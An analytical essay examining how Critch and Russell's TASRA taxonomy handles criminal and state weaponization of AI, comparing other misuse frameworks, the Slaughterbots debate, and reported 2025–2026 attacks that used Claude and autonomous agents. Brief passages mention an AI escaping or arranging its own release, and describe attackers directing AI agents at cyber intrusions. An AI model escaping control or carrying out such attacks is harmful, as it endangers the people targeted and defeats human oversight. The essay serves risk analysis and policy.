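# Criminal and State Weaponization of AI in Critch and Russell's TASRA Taxonomy

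## What the taxonomy says about criminals and states

Critch and Russell (2023) sort the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could do to a whole society into six types in *TASRA*, short for "A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI". The last two types are criminal weaponization, which is harm that private people or groups intend, for instance through terrorism, and state weaponization, which is harm that governments intend, chiefly in war. *TASRA* uses seven short fictional stories to show how the other four types might unfold, but gives only brief examples of the two weaponization types, followed by proposals for prevention. Critch and Russell were both researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

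The paper appeared in June 2023, a few weeks after leading AI scientists and executives signed a public statement listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng had just called for a more concrete account of the dangers. In a forum post also titled *TASRA*, Critch (2023) presented the paper as partly a response to such calls. He also hoped to persuade a wider public that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to find risks, and he called the paper's decision tree its most important figure.

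### Five questions about the creators

The tree starts with a societal-scale harm caused by AI. Critch and Russell use this term for harm to an entire society, but they also include harms to individuals and groups that become widespread enough. The reader then answers up to five questions, continuing after each "yes" and stopping at the first "no".

| Question | Where a "no" leads |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the AI? | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility: many creators, none of them uniquely accountable |
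| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2, "bigger than expected": an AI with modest aims escapes, spreads or finds an unforeseen use |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3, "worse than expected": an ambitious, well-meant AI does harm by mistake |
| Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | Type 4, willful indifference: creators accept harm as a side effect of profit or influence |
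| Are they mainly state actors, working on behalf of a government body? | Type 5, criminal weaponization: non-state creators use AI to inflict harm on purpose |
| (Yes to all five) | Type 6, state weaponization: states use AI to inflict harm in war, civil war or law enforcement |

A case therefore reaches the weaponization types only if one group made the AI, foresaw a major impact, foresaw a substantial risk and meant the AI to hurt someone. Purpose separates Type 4 from Types 5 and 6. A company that knows its product spreads misinformation and keeps selling it belongs in Type 4, because the damage is a by-product of pursuing profit. If a group builds the same product to hurt people, the case is Type 5 or Type 6.

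Read literally, the fifth question makes "criminal" a leftover category that covers everyone who intends harm and does not mainly act for a government. It would include a rebel army whether or not any court would convict its members, and a government fighting a lawful war would still fall under Type 6. Critch and Russell do not discuss such cases, but they are more interested in accountability than legality. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group and whether they acted deliberately, because they think the answers suggest where to look for new risks and which policies might work. The kind of weapon does not affect the classification, nor does the number of victims once the harm is large enough to count.

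### Fault trees and what exhaustiveness buys

The tree is modeled on fault tree analysis, a method developed in American missile and aerospace programs in the 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a NASA manual, describes the method. The analyst picks one undesired event, the "top event", such as the rupture of a pressure tank, and works backwards to its possible causes, which are joined by logic gates. An OR gate passes a fault upward if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur. The finished diagram shows which combinations of faults can cause the rupture.

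Critch and Russell borrow from this the idea that the endpoints together cover every case if the branches at every fork exhaust the logical possibilities. Each fork in TASRA is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the creators intended harm. Five such questions in a chain give six endpoints, and every case falls under one of them.

Engineers make a more modest claim for real fault trees. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree contains only the faults the analyst judges realistic, not all possible failures. So TASRA's coverage comes from the yes-or-no form of its questions and has little to do with engineering practice. TASRA's tree sorts harms, but it has no gates, so it cannot show several causes combining to produce a harm.

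Yes-or-no questions cover every case only if each question has an answer, and "did the creators intend harm?" may not have one if an AI has many creators with different aims. Critch and Russell therefore first ask whether the creators are a unified group. They call Type 1 a hedge against gaps in the other five types, and illustrate it with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from various companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.

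Critch and Russell call an earlier scheme, Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), useful but non-exhaustive, because it presumes that the creators of a given AI share a single intention. Yampolskiy sorts the ways an AI can become dangerous into eight categories, by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (someone's purpose, someone's mistake, the system's environment, or changes the AI makes to itself). TASRA's summary of the scheme omits the last cause.

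This criticism seems right about the grid but a little harsh on the text, since Yampolskiy does remark that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each one is safe alone. However, he makes the remark under self-improving systems, where it hardly belongs, and the grid has no better cell for it. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) had a related problem when they adapted his scheme for *The AI Risk Repository*, a database of risks from published frameworks. They had to add an "other" option for risks they could not attribute to either a human or an AI, and 21 percent of the risks they coded went into it.

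Yampolskiy's older grid, however, separates AI that somebody builds to do harm from AI that somebody corrupts after release, for example by flipping a sign in a medical system's objective so that it tries to maximize cancer cases. TASRA doesn't make this distinction. Yampolskiy considered deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, but he also foresaw trouble in telling a "malevolent AI" from a merely more effective military weapon. Critch and Russell at least avoid that problem by dividing deliberate harm by actor, because a weapon that a state uses to do large-scale harm goes under Type 6 whether or not anyone calls it malevolent.

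Being exhaustive does not make a taxonomy useful. Critch and Russell acknowledge this, noting that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would give an exhaustive taxonomy with two endpoints and no analytical benefit. Their test is whether a taxonomy reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, places TASRA among a dozen or so rival schemes and finds the categories in this literature fairly subjective. TASRA's exhaustiveness does not answer that criticism, because Critch and Russell still had to choose the five questions that determine where each harm falls in the tree.

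### Type 5: criminal weaponization

The stories for Types 1 to 4 each explain how the harm happens. In "The Production Web", competing firms gradually hand their management over to software, until fully automated companies trade mainly with one another and use up resources that people need to live. In "Harmful A/B Testing", a company's automated experiments show that it gains users when users create problems for each other that only its tools can solve. Employees complain and an outside auditor cannot understand the system, but the company carries on.

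For Type 5, criminal weaponization, Critch and Russell write that "no stories will be provided" because it is not difficult to envision AI causing harm in the hands of people looking for trouble. They give two brief examples instead. Somebody could use an algorithm that pilots delivery drones to carry explosive charges, or could alter the goal of a therapy algorithm so that it delivers psychological trauma. In both examples, a person repurposes an AI system that was built for a harmless purpose, and it is unclear whether that person counts as one of its "creators".

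The discussion then goes straight to how developers can stop other people from modifying an AI system for harmful ends. Its example is a tool that describes the contents of a picture, which its makers want to release without letting the public use it to target or study individuals. TASRA proposes program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it computes the same results but nobody can usefully reverse-engineer it.

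Neither example describes harm on a societal scale, which is the only kind the tree covers. One drone with a bomb would not cause that much harm, and Critch and Russell do not say how many drones there are, how the attackers got the piloting software or why nobody stopped them. The therapy example comes closer, since one altered program could reach everybody who uses it, but they do not describe who alters it or how the change gets past the people who run the service.

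Malicious people appear in one of the seven stories, under Type 2. A social media company generates artificial hate speech to build a better filter. The collection leaks, and people who want to incite hatred use its contents as "scientifically proven insults". The company meant no harm and did not expect a large impact, so the case counts as "bigger than expected" rather than weaponization.

### Type 6: state weaponization

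Critch and Russell don't explain why the section on states has no story; their remark about stories applies only to the Type 5 section. They first suggest that their proposed defenses against criminals could also work against states without strong AI laboratories of their own. Capable states are the difficult case, and the "elephant" in the room with them is that AI can be used in war.

According to TASRA, some people argue that nations could use casualty-free battles between mechanical drones to find out who would win a lethal war without fighting it. This would be a major improvement on current warfare if it went no further, but the same capabilities are not technologically far from the mass killing of people by weaponized drones. Escalation could bring unprecedented violence and death, along with fear and oppression among the targeted populations.

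The technical half of this argument is easy to accept, since a drone that can find and destroy another drone probably needs little change to find and destroy a person. The political half is underdeveloped, because Critch and Russell don't explain why states that had settled for a bloodless contest would move on to killing. The losing side would presumably have the strongest motive, since it could reject the result and fight on, but that is an inference and not a mechanism they propose. They also don't discuss civil war or law enforcement in this section, although the decision tree lists both under Type 6, so the taxonomy covers a government that turns AI on its own population without describing that case.

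As with Type 5, most of the section is about how to respond. Computer scientists can refuse to help design lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack people without further human intervention. As a more positive contribution, Critch and Russell propose research on AI that could help states mediate disputes and share control of powerful systems.

### Why the stories stop at Type 4

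The stated reason for omitting a story, that criminal misuse is easy to imagine, is short enough to look like a dismissal. There is a better case for the omission, but it requires some inference. Critch and Russell open by observing that most research papers on societal-scale risk had so far dealt with a single advanced AI system that is misaligned, meaning roughly that it pursues goals its users do not share. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* had modeled humanity and its machines as one human facing one machine, a picture he and Critch now judged inadequate. An entire industry slipping out of human control was a strange idea to readers used to that picture, and a story could make it believable, but they could already imagine a terrorist with a drone.

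On this reading, Critch and Russell told stories about the less familiar risks and used the pages on misuse to discuss remedies because readers lacked them. They never say this, but it fits how they divide their space and their own test of usefulness. By that test, if weaponization is not a new risk, Types 5 and 6 are worth including only for the interventions they suggest.

There is some evidence that misuse was the familiar risk. Slattery and colleagues reviewed 74 documents, including TASRA, and found that 73 percent covered malicious actors and misuse, while 7 percent covered risks from interactions among multiple AI systems. This comparison somewhat overstates the case, though the gap remains large after allowing for its flaws. Misuse is a broad category with three parts, the most common of which (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm) appears in 60 percent of documents, while multi-agent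 risk is a single narrow part of a different category. The 7 percent is also probably too low, because the reviewers did not code TASRA as covering multi-agent risks, even though it includes the flash crash and "The Production Web". Finally, the collection runs to the end of 2025, so it is an imperfect guide to what readers knew in mid-2023.

Still, people can be familiar with a danger without understanding it in detail. Chin complains that work on catastrophic AI risk seldom traces, step by step, how present systems could lead to disaster, and the complaint fits these two sections of TASRA well. The missing detail also matters for the remedies, because obfuscation might hinder attackers who get hold of a finished piloting program and need to alter it, but it does nothing against attackers who write their own.

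## Other analyses of misuse and the stories they tell

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that a drone that delivers packages and one that delivers explosives may differ very little in capability, five years before TASRA used the example of a delivery drone with an explosive charge. It also worked out how AI changes an attacker's options and included stories in which attackers use those options. Critch and Russell do neither for Types 5 and 6.

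Brundage and colleagues sort misuse by what it threatens. Digital security covers computer systems, physical security covers people and infrastructure, and political security covers a society's ability to debate public matters freely and truthfully. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, since somebody can hack a machine to injure people. Because they don't sort by attacker, a gang and a government that break into the same power grid fall into the same category, whereas TASRA puts the gang in Type 5 and the government in Type 6.

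### Three stories from 2018

Brundage and colleagues derive their threats from general properties of AI systems. One is scalability, which means that once a system can do a task, its owner can do far more of it by adding computing power or making copies. They apply this to spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches a victim and writes a message tailored to them. The research takes skilled labor, so attackers have had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and many poor ones. If software does the research and writing, attackers face less of a tradeoff and can target people who previously weren't worth the effort.

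AI can also give attackers anonymity and psychological distance. An assassin who sends a machine need not be at the scene or look at the victim. Brundage and colleagues note that military drone operators, who do watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress, and they infer that more people could be willing to kill if they didn't have to watch. Finally, AI spreads quickly because other researchers often reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks. TASRA's five questions are all about the creators, so its tree doesn't capture changes like these.

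The stories illustrate these properties. In the first, security researchers use neural networks to improve "fuzzing", a way of finding software flaws by trying huge numbers of varied inputs. For a year or two this helps large companies and governments protect themselves. Then criminal groups in eastern Europe adopt the technique and release WannaLaugh, a program that locks people's devices until they pay. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay 300 euros each. Software makers stop it by using uninfected machines to hunt down infected ones, but this wrecks millions more devices.

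Another story is written as an investigator's report. A cleaning robot waits in a ministry's underground car park, follows two of the ministry's own robots of the same brand into a service elevator, and spends the night among them. The next day it cleans the building until its camera identifies the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where somebody paid cash for it, but they have no further leads.

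The third story is about Avinash, a man angry that his government does nothing about cyberattacks and corruption. He writes long complaints online, orders materials for a protest sign and buys smoke bombs for a speech in a park. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. The officer tells him that the system is 99.9 percent accurate and that he can't argue with that.

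The cleaning robot story makes the best comparison with TASRA. Like the delivery drone story, it involves somebody repurposing a commercial machine, but it fills in the missing steps by showing how the killer got the robot, why the guards noticed nothing and why the police cannot find a suspect. Each step suggests a defense, such as verifying the identity of a building's robots. The Avinash story covers state weaponization in law enforcement, another gap in TASRA. However, only the WannaLaugh story depicts harm on a societal scale, and Brundage and colleagues present all three stories as illustrations, not forecasts.

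### Misuse from below and from above

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), published the same month as TASRA, divides catastrophes by source: malicious use, competitive races, accidents in organizations, and AI systems that escape control. Within malicious use, it distinguishes "bottom-up" misuse by individuals and small groups from "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations that want to entrench their power.

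This resembles TASRA's split between criminals and states, but Hendrycks and colleagues also explain how one kind of misuse can lead to the other. Fear of terrorists with AI gives a government a reason to watch everybody and to restrict powerful systems to a few trusted parties. If it goes too far, it may gain the means to make its rule permanent. TASRA's tree can't represent that connection, so a policymaker who used only the tree could miss that a remedy for Type 5 might make Type 6 worse.

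Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the bottom-up danger with a story about bioterrorism. In it, a company shares a biological design model with approved researchers, and the model leaks. An extremist group has tried for years to make a deadly virus but lacked the expertise. It uses the model to succeed, and millions of people die. Hendrycks and colleagues say they keep the story "somewhat vague" to avoid inspiring anyone.

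"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" treats military AI as a product of competitive races rather than as malicious use, on the grounds that governments may build weapons they would rather nobody had because they do not trust their rivals to hold back. A leader might even accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction to avoid a 99 percent chance of losing a war. In the paper's story "Automated Warfare", several militaries fear a surprise attack and give AI increasing control over retaliation. One system then mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates, the other side's systems respond, and the war ends before anyone understands how it began.

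Brundage and colleagues had deliberately left out this kind of disaster because it comes from the interaction of people who are not malicious. In TASRA it would probably count as state weaponization, since the militaries built their systems to hurt an enemy, although nobody wanted the war that followed. I would put more weight on the race than on the intent, because the remedy is an agreement that rivals can trust, and finding the malicious party would not help.

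### Slaughterbots

Russell had already made *Slaughterbots*, probably the best-known story about AI weapons. The film, which runs just under eight minutes, premiered in November 2017 at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. It opens with the head of a fictional arms company showing an audience a tiny drone that recognizes a face, flies to the person's head and sets off a small explosive charge. Unidentified attackers then use such drones to kill members of the US Congress and university students in several countries.

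In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell said that he and his colleagues had been failing to get their worry across. A senior Defense Department official had seriously told him that autonomous weapons posed no risk of taking over the world like Skynet, the malevolent computer in the *Terminator* films. Russell was instead worried about what Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019) called "robots that obey the wrong human".

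Russell argues that the need for pilots limits how many people a small group can kill with remotely piloted drones, since an attack with ten thousand of them requires a great many pilots. If each drone finds and attacks its own target, that limit disappears and, as he told Crowder, "you can have as much death as you want." He compared this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same operation as often as required.

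Russell's 2022 article, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, described an armed quadcopter that could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish and kill at close range with three grams of explosive. One shipping container might hold a million of them. Their owner could program them to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of a religious group. They would leave no radioactive crater, and a conflict could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold. Russell thought each one would need to be only 50 percent reliable, which makes them easier to build than a self-driving car.

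### The dispute with Scharre

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, was unimpressed. In the opening of his reply, published as CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) by the Center for a New American Security, he granted that the film worked as propaganda but thought it failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban. He accepted that engineers could build the drones. His complaint was about four other assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reproduces:

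- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defense against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre rated these from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Governments were already working on ways to shoot down, jam and trap small drones, and he thought something as simple as chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also doubted a treaty would help, because terrorists could already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons and no ban would prevent that.

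Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They argued that history contradicted Scharre's doubts about a ban, and that expecting an unregulated arms race to make people safer was wishful thinking. A few weeks earlier, Russell had given Crowder the historical example of chemical weapons. Anyone can find recipes for them, but the treaty against them has kept them out of mass production, partly because chemical companies have to check who places large orders.

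The two sides were closer than the titles of their essays suggest. Russell agreed that terrorists would be able to build autonomous weapons in small quantities, but he didn't think this mattered much, because an attacker with a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots". A massacre on the film's scale takes tens of thousands of drones, and therefore a factory. The two sides still disagree about whether governments will build such factories and then lose control of the drones. In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre likewise wrote that people who agree about the technology can still disagree about politics and institutions. He expected more attacks like a recent one in which 13 homemade drones struck a Russian air base in Syria, but not attacks big enough to count as mass destruction.

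TASRA's example doesn't give the number of drones. This matters because, by Russell's own reasoning, autonomy becomes dangerous only when there are too many drones for people to pilot.

Later events have supported Russell's side on at least one point. Drones have been strategically decisive in Ukraine despite countermeasures, although Choussat (2026) reports that three quarters of some types never reach their targets. He also argues that countermeasures have pushed armies toward more autonomy, which makes sense because a drone that steers itself has no radio link to jam. Choussat expects states to create a new class of weapon of mass destruction step by step in this way, and terrorists to benefit. The claim about terrorists is still a forecast, and it is the one Scharre most doubted.

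Someone can accept the threat without accepting Russell's remedy. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who develops cheap autonomous drones, wrote that he feared the slaughterbots were coming and concluded that governments should fund research on defenses right away.

### Tiddlywinks

Russell also ridiculed the idea of casualty-free drone battles in his 2022 article, a year before TASRA described them favorably. If robot battles could settle wars, he wrote, "we could also settle wars by playing tiddlywinks", a children's game. He thought real wars end when one side or both can no longer bear the death and destruction.

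The two passages do not strictly contradict each other, because TASRA praises robot battles only on the condition that the fighting stops there. But it leaves out Russell's earlier argument that the fighting wouldn't stop there, because a side that has lost only machines has not yet suffered anything that would make it give up.

### Actors, capabilities and added help

By 2025 and 2026, much of the work on misuse had moved from describing possible attacks to measuring how much AI helps particular attackers. The central concept is marginal risk, the risk a new AI model adds to what people can already do without it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a warning from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than 100 experts, that such comparisons can mislead because researchers often lack a shared baseline.

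A trial with a control group is one way to get a baseline. Zhang describes a March 2026 study in which novices answered questions about biosecurity, some using several leading language models and others using only ordinary internet search. The group with the models was about four times as accurate. That is a large effect, but the study tested novices' knowledge, not their laboratory work. Experts might gain much less, or something different.

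Zhang proposes specifying the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. He finds little consistency in how twelve AI developers describe attackers in their safety policies. Magic's policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Other policies mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, or refer only to terrorists, and at least three describe no attacker.

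The omission makes it harder to design tests of a model's capabilities. Evaluators testing whether a model can complete a dangerous task have to decide whether to give it five attempts or a hundred, and the right number depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has. Zhang argues that even a partial description of the attacker helps evaluators calibrate their tests, while a bare label does not. TASRA's "criminal" and "state" are bare labels meant to identify who is accountable, so a company testing a model against Type 5 would have to supply the other details about the attacker.

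Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, go further and attach numbers. They chose nine kinds of cyberattack and broke the risk of each into four factors, which combine roughly as follows:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated each factor without AI and then estimated how AI would change it, using models' scores on hacking tests as evidence. Because the formula multiplies the factors, modest changes compound. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised their success rate by half, the expected damage would triple.

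AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether it helped amateurs or experts more, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. These results depend heavily on judgment. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, while language models simulating experts supplied estimates at scale. The models often predicted a smaller effect than the humans. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which they published so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements.

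### Whether misuse needs stories

Russell's experience with *Slaughterbots* suggests that misuse is harder to envision than TASRA assumes. The Pentagon official pictured Skynet. At the 2017 meeting, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI mistook the film's fictional sales pitch for a real one. All of them could imagine AI weapons, but they imagined very different things. Critch and Russell may have seen no need for another story once the film had reached tens of millions of people, but the film doesn't illustrate their other example, the altered therapy program.

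A story also gives critics specific assumptions to challenge. Scharre could list four because the film's plot depended on them, and the argument that followed showed where people really disagreed. Nobody could do the same with TASRA's sentence about delivery drones, which assumes almost nothing. Murray and colleagues want numbers because those also give critics something specific to challenge, but they too had to choose and construct scenarios before they could estimate anything.

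Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely. If each of Scharre's four assumptions independently had an even chance of being true, all four would hold only about one time in sixteen, and few viewers of the film will work that out. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss the danger because the film's plot has been refuted. A government could use the drones itself, without needing terrorists to steal them or organize anything. A category like state weaponization is useful because it covers attacks that no one has thought to write a story about.

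Stories still enter the debate when analysts refuse to tell them. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, observes that militaries and arms manufacturers present autonomous weapons as precise and clean. A general warning about escalation is a weak answer to that story.

Biological weapons are the hardest case, because a detailed story might help someone carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues were right to be vague, but the steps they left out are also the places where a defender could intervene. Their story still identifies two weak points, a leaked model and a group that wants to kill but lacks the expertise. For this kind of weapon, a profile like Zhang's may be more useful than a more detailed story. Evaluators can use it to decide whose abilities to test for, without anyone writing down how such a person would make the weapon.

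## Whether cases of misuse fit the decision tree

Misuse of AI usually involves at least two parties, whoever built the system and whoever used it against someone. TASRA's five questions all concern the "creators", a word that Critch and Russell never define. It could mean only the people who built the AI, or it could also include people who modify it or put it to a new use. Most real cases change type depending on which meaning one chooses.

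### The delivery drone on the narrow reading

On the narrow reading, Critch and Russell's own example of criminal weaponization, the delivery drone, doesn't belong in that category. Suppose a company writes software to pilot parcel drones and somebody else uses it to deliver explosives. If the company expected the software to have little effect on society, the case is Type 2. If it expected to transform deliveries and saw no serious danger, the case is Type 3. If it foresaw attacks like this one and sold the software anyway, the case is Type 4. The case can't be Type 5, criminal weaponization, because the company never meant to hurt anyone and the bomber's intentions don't count. Brundage and colleagues' exploding cleaning robot would be classified the same way.

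Much of the text supports this reading. Critch and Russell write that Types 2 to 6 depend on what the creators intend and whether the technology serves those intentions well. A hijacked parcel drone serves its makers' intentions badly. The decision tree gives "an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype" as an example of Type 2, and it describes Type 5 as cases in which criminals "create AI to intentionally inflict harms".

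Story 2a, "Hate Speech Leak", also fits the narrow reading. The people who spread the leaked insults want to do harm, yet Critch and Russell file the story under Type 2. They note that the company's release was an accident and recommend professional standards and AI systems that can predict and limit their own impact, but they don't discuss what to do about the people spreading the insults.

One possible compromise is to count people who alter an AI as its creators, but not people who merely use it or its output. That would put the therapy program with the altered goal in Type 5 and leave the hate speech in Type 2. The drone is still hard to classify, since software that can fly a parcel to an address may need no alteration to fly a bomb there. The compromise also fails for the many attackers who now use unmodified commercial chatbots.

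### The case for the wide reading

The Type 5 section is about AI that falls into the wrong hands, a category that would make little sense if only the AI's builders counted. The description of Type 1 refers to accountability for a technology's "creation or use", and Type 6 covers AI "deployed by states", whoever built it. The Type 6 section also mentions states without strong AI laboratories, and such states would mostly have to get their AI from others.

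The taxonomy's concern with accountability also supports the wide reading, since it would be strange to explain who was accountable for the drone bomb without mentioning the bomber. Critch and Russell probably meant the wide reading, even though the narrow one is closer to the tree's wording.

Counting people who misuse a technology among its creators causes problems, however. Story 2a becomes a case of criminal weaponization, although Critch and Russell place it elsewhere. The tree's first question is also a problem. If the drone company and the bomber are both creators, they are not a unified group, so the case ends at Type 1 before reaching the question about intentions. To get it to Type 5, the reader has to treat the bomber as primarily accountable for the drone bomb and ignore the company. But the company may have left its software unprotected, and a policymaker would want to know that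 too. Because the tree gives each case only one endpoint, it leaves out one party when two are responsible.

### An earlier tree with a branch for stolen AI

Critch had already helped to design a tree that dealt with this better. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sorted the ways in which people might come to deploy an AI whose effects humanity could neither stop nor survive. They distinguished five:

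- No single team was primarily responsible for developing the AI.
- The team failed to recognize how powerful it was.
- The team failed to recognize that it was misaligned.
- The deployment happened without the team's permission.
- The team permitted the deployment.

The branch for deployment without permission covers accidental releases, theft by hackers, seizure by a military or terrorist group using physical force, and an AI arranging its own release. Under permitted deployment, Critch and Krueger list indifference, malice and confusion. In the case of confusion, somebody uses bad moral arguments to persuade the developers to deploy the AI. Their example of malice is a military or terrorist organization that develops such an AI in the mistaken hope of controlling it and using it to threaten its enemies.

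The categories resemble TASRA's closely enough to guess how they changed. Scattered responsibility, unrecognized power and unrecognized misalignment probably became Types 1, 2 and 3, indifference became Type 4, and malice became Types 5 and 6, divided by actor. TASRA omits confusion and the entire branch for AI that somebody releases or takes against its developers' wishes.

TASRA kept the remedy for that missing branch, though. To avoid unauthorized deployment, Critch and Krueger call for measures that help well-meaning developers prevent harmful uses of their inventions, which is almost exactly the problem TASRA addresses under criminal weaponization. So the Type 5 box in the tree describes malicious developers, while the Type 5 section is mostly about honest developers whose work somebody else abuses. If this guess is right, it explains why the paper supports both readings of "creators".

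Putting the branch back would help only partly. *ARCHES* dealt only with AI that could cause human extinction, and most of the stolen systems it describes are dangerous before anyone steals them, unlike a parcel drone. The closest match is what Critch and Krueger call "conversion", in which an AI already in use becomes dangerous, for instance because its developers failed to control how others interact with it. The branch also groups hackers, armies and terrorists together, so restoring it would lose TASRA's distinction between criminals and states.

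The AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues maintain at MIT, instead records separately which entity causes a risk (a human or an AI), whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The drone bomb is then a human, intentional, post-deployment risk, and nobody has to decide whether the bomber is a creator. The disadvantage is that a gang and an army get the same three codes. Any carelessness by the software company would need a separate entry.

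### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Real cases of misuse are now easy to find because AI companies publish reports on them. The most detailed report is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a representative sample. The company also sees only the misuse of its own model, Claude, that it detects.

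One set of cases involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. With Claude's help, they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also got into an airline's systems that held the records of tens of millions of passengers, and they reached the data of roughly 200 customers of a software company by going through that company. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and contacted the authorities and the victims.

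Another operation appears to have been Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and manufacturers of military drones. The attackers stole the complete development kit for one drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

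Some attackers build their own tools. CyberInsider, summarizing a Google report from September 2026, describes a financially motivated attacker who used a group of cooperating AI agents to build and launch a large-scale operation to steal login credentials in less than six hours. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a growing shift from prompting chatbots to deploying autonomous systems of this kind. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both established hacking groups, many of which work for states, and ordinary cybercriminals are adopting such systems.

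The largest case is the theft of more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance found that the attackers had used its internal AI tool (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*).

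The table sorts these cases, along with a hypothetical military that buys its AI from a private company.

| Case | Narrow reading | Wide reading | Societal scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals using Claude | Type 4, or Type 3 if Anthropic expected no substantial risk | Type 5 | Possibly, given the number of people whose data was exposed |
| Russian spies using Claude | Type 4 or Type 3, as above | Type 6 | Doubtful alone, more plausible as part of the war |
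| A thief with a self-built system of AI agents | Type 5, unless "the AI" is the model underneath | Type 5 | Unclear |
| A military buying a company's AI | Type 3, 4, 5 or 6, depending on the company | Type 6 | Depends on what the military does with it |
| North Korean hackers using Binance's AI tool | Probably Type 2 | Type 6 | Doubtful alone |

### What the narrow reading does to developers

On the narrow reading, the criminals and the spies who used Claude get the same classification, because the decision tree's questions are about Anthropic in both cases. Anthropic is a unified group, expects its models to have a major impact, and doesn't intend harm. In its September report, it warns that the risks will increase as models become more capable, unless developers and defenders act. If that warning amounts to expecting a substantial risk, the cases are Type 4, "willful indifference".

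This label is odd for a company that looks for misuse, bans the accounts and publishes what it finds. A rival that had never thought about the danger would get the milder Type 3. None of the five questions is about precautions, so a developer gets a harsher label for foreseeing a risk, even if it tried to prevent the harm. The wide reading avoids this unfairness to careful developers, but careless ones also escape the harsher label.

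A thief who builds a system of agents is both builder and attacker, but the case may be harder to classify if the system relies on somebody else's model. In one intrusion that CyberInsider describes, the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of instructions written in advance. If "the AI" means the whole assembly, its creator is a criminal and the case is Type 5 on either reading. If it means the chatbot, the case is another example of repurposing. Attackers have also used ready-made systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns of intrusions with ARTEX and similar frameworks for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a network with its owner's consent to find weaknesses.

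In the military example, the classification can depend heavily on the company's business model. If a company builds a weapon under a government contract, it acts on behalf of a government body, and the case is Type 6 even on the narrow reading. If it sells the military a general-purpose model, the case is Type 3 or 4. If it designs a lethal drone on its own initiative and then looks for buyers, like the fictional firm in *Slaughterbots*, it intends the AI to hurt people but isn't a state actor. On the narrow reading, the resulting war is then a case of criminal weaponization, which is surely the wrong classification.

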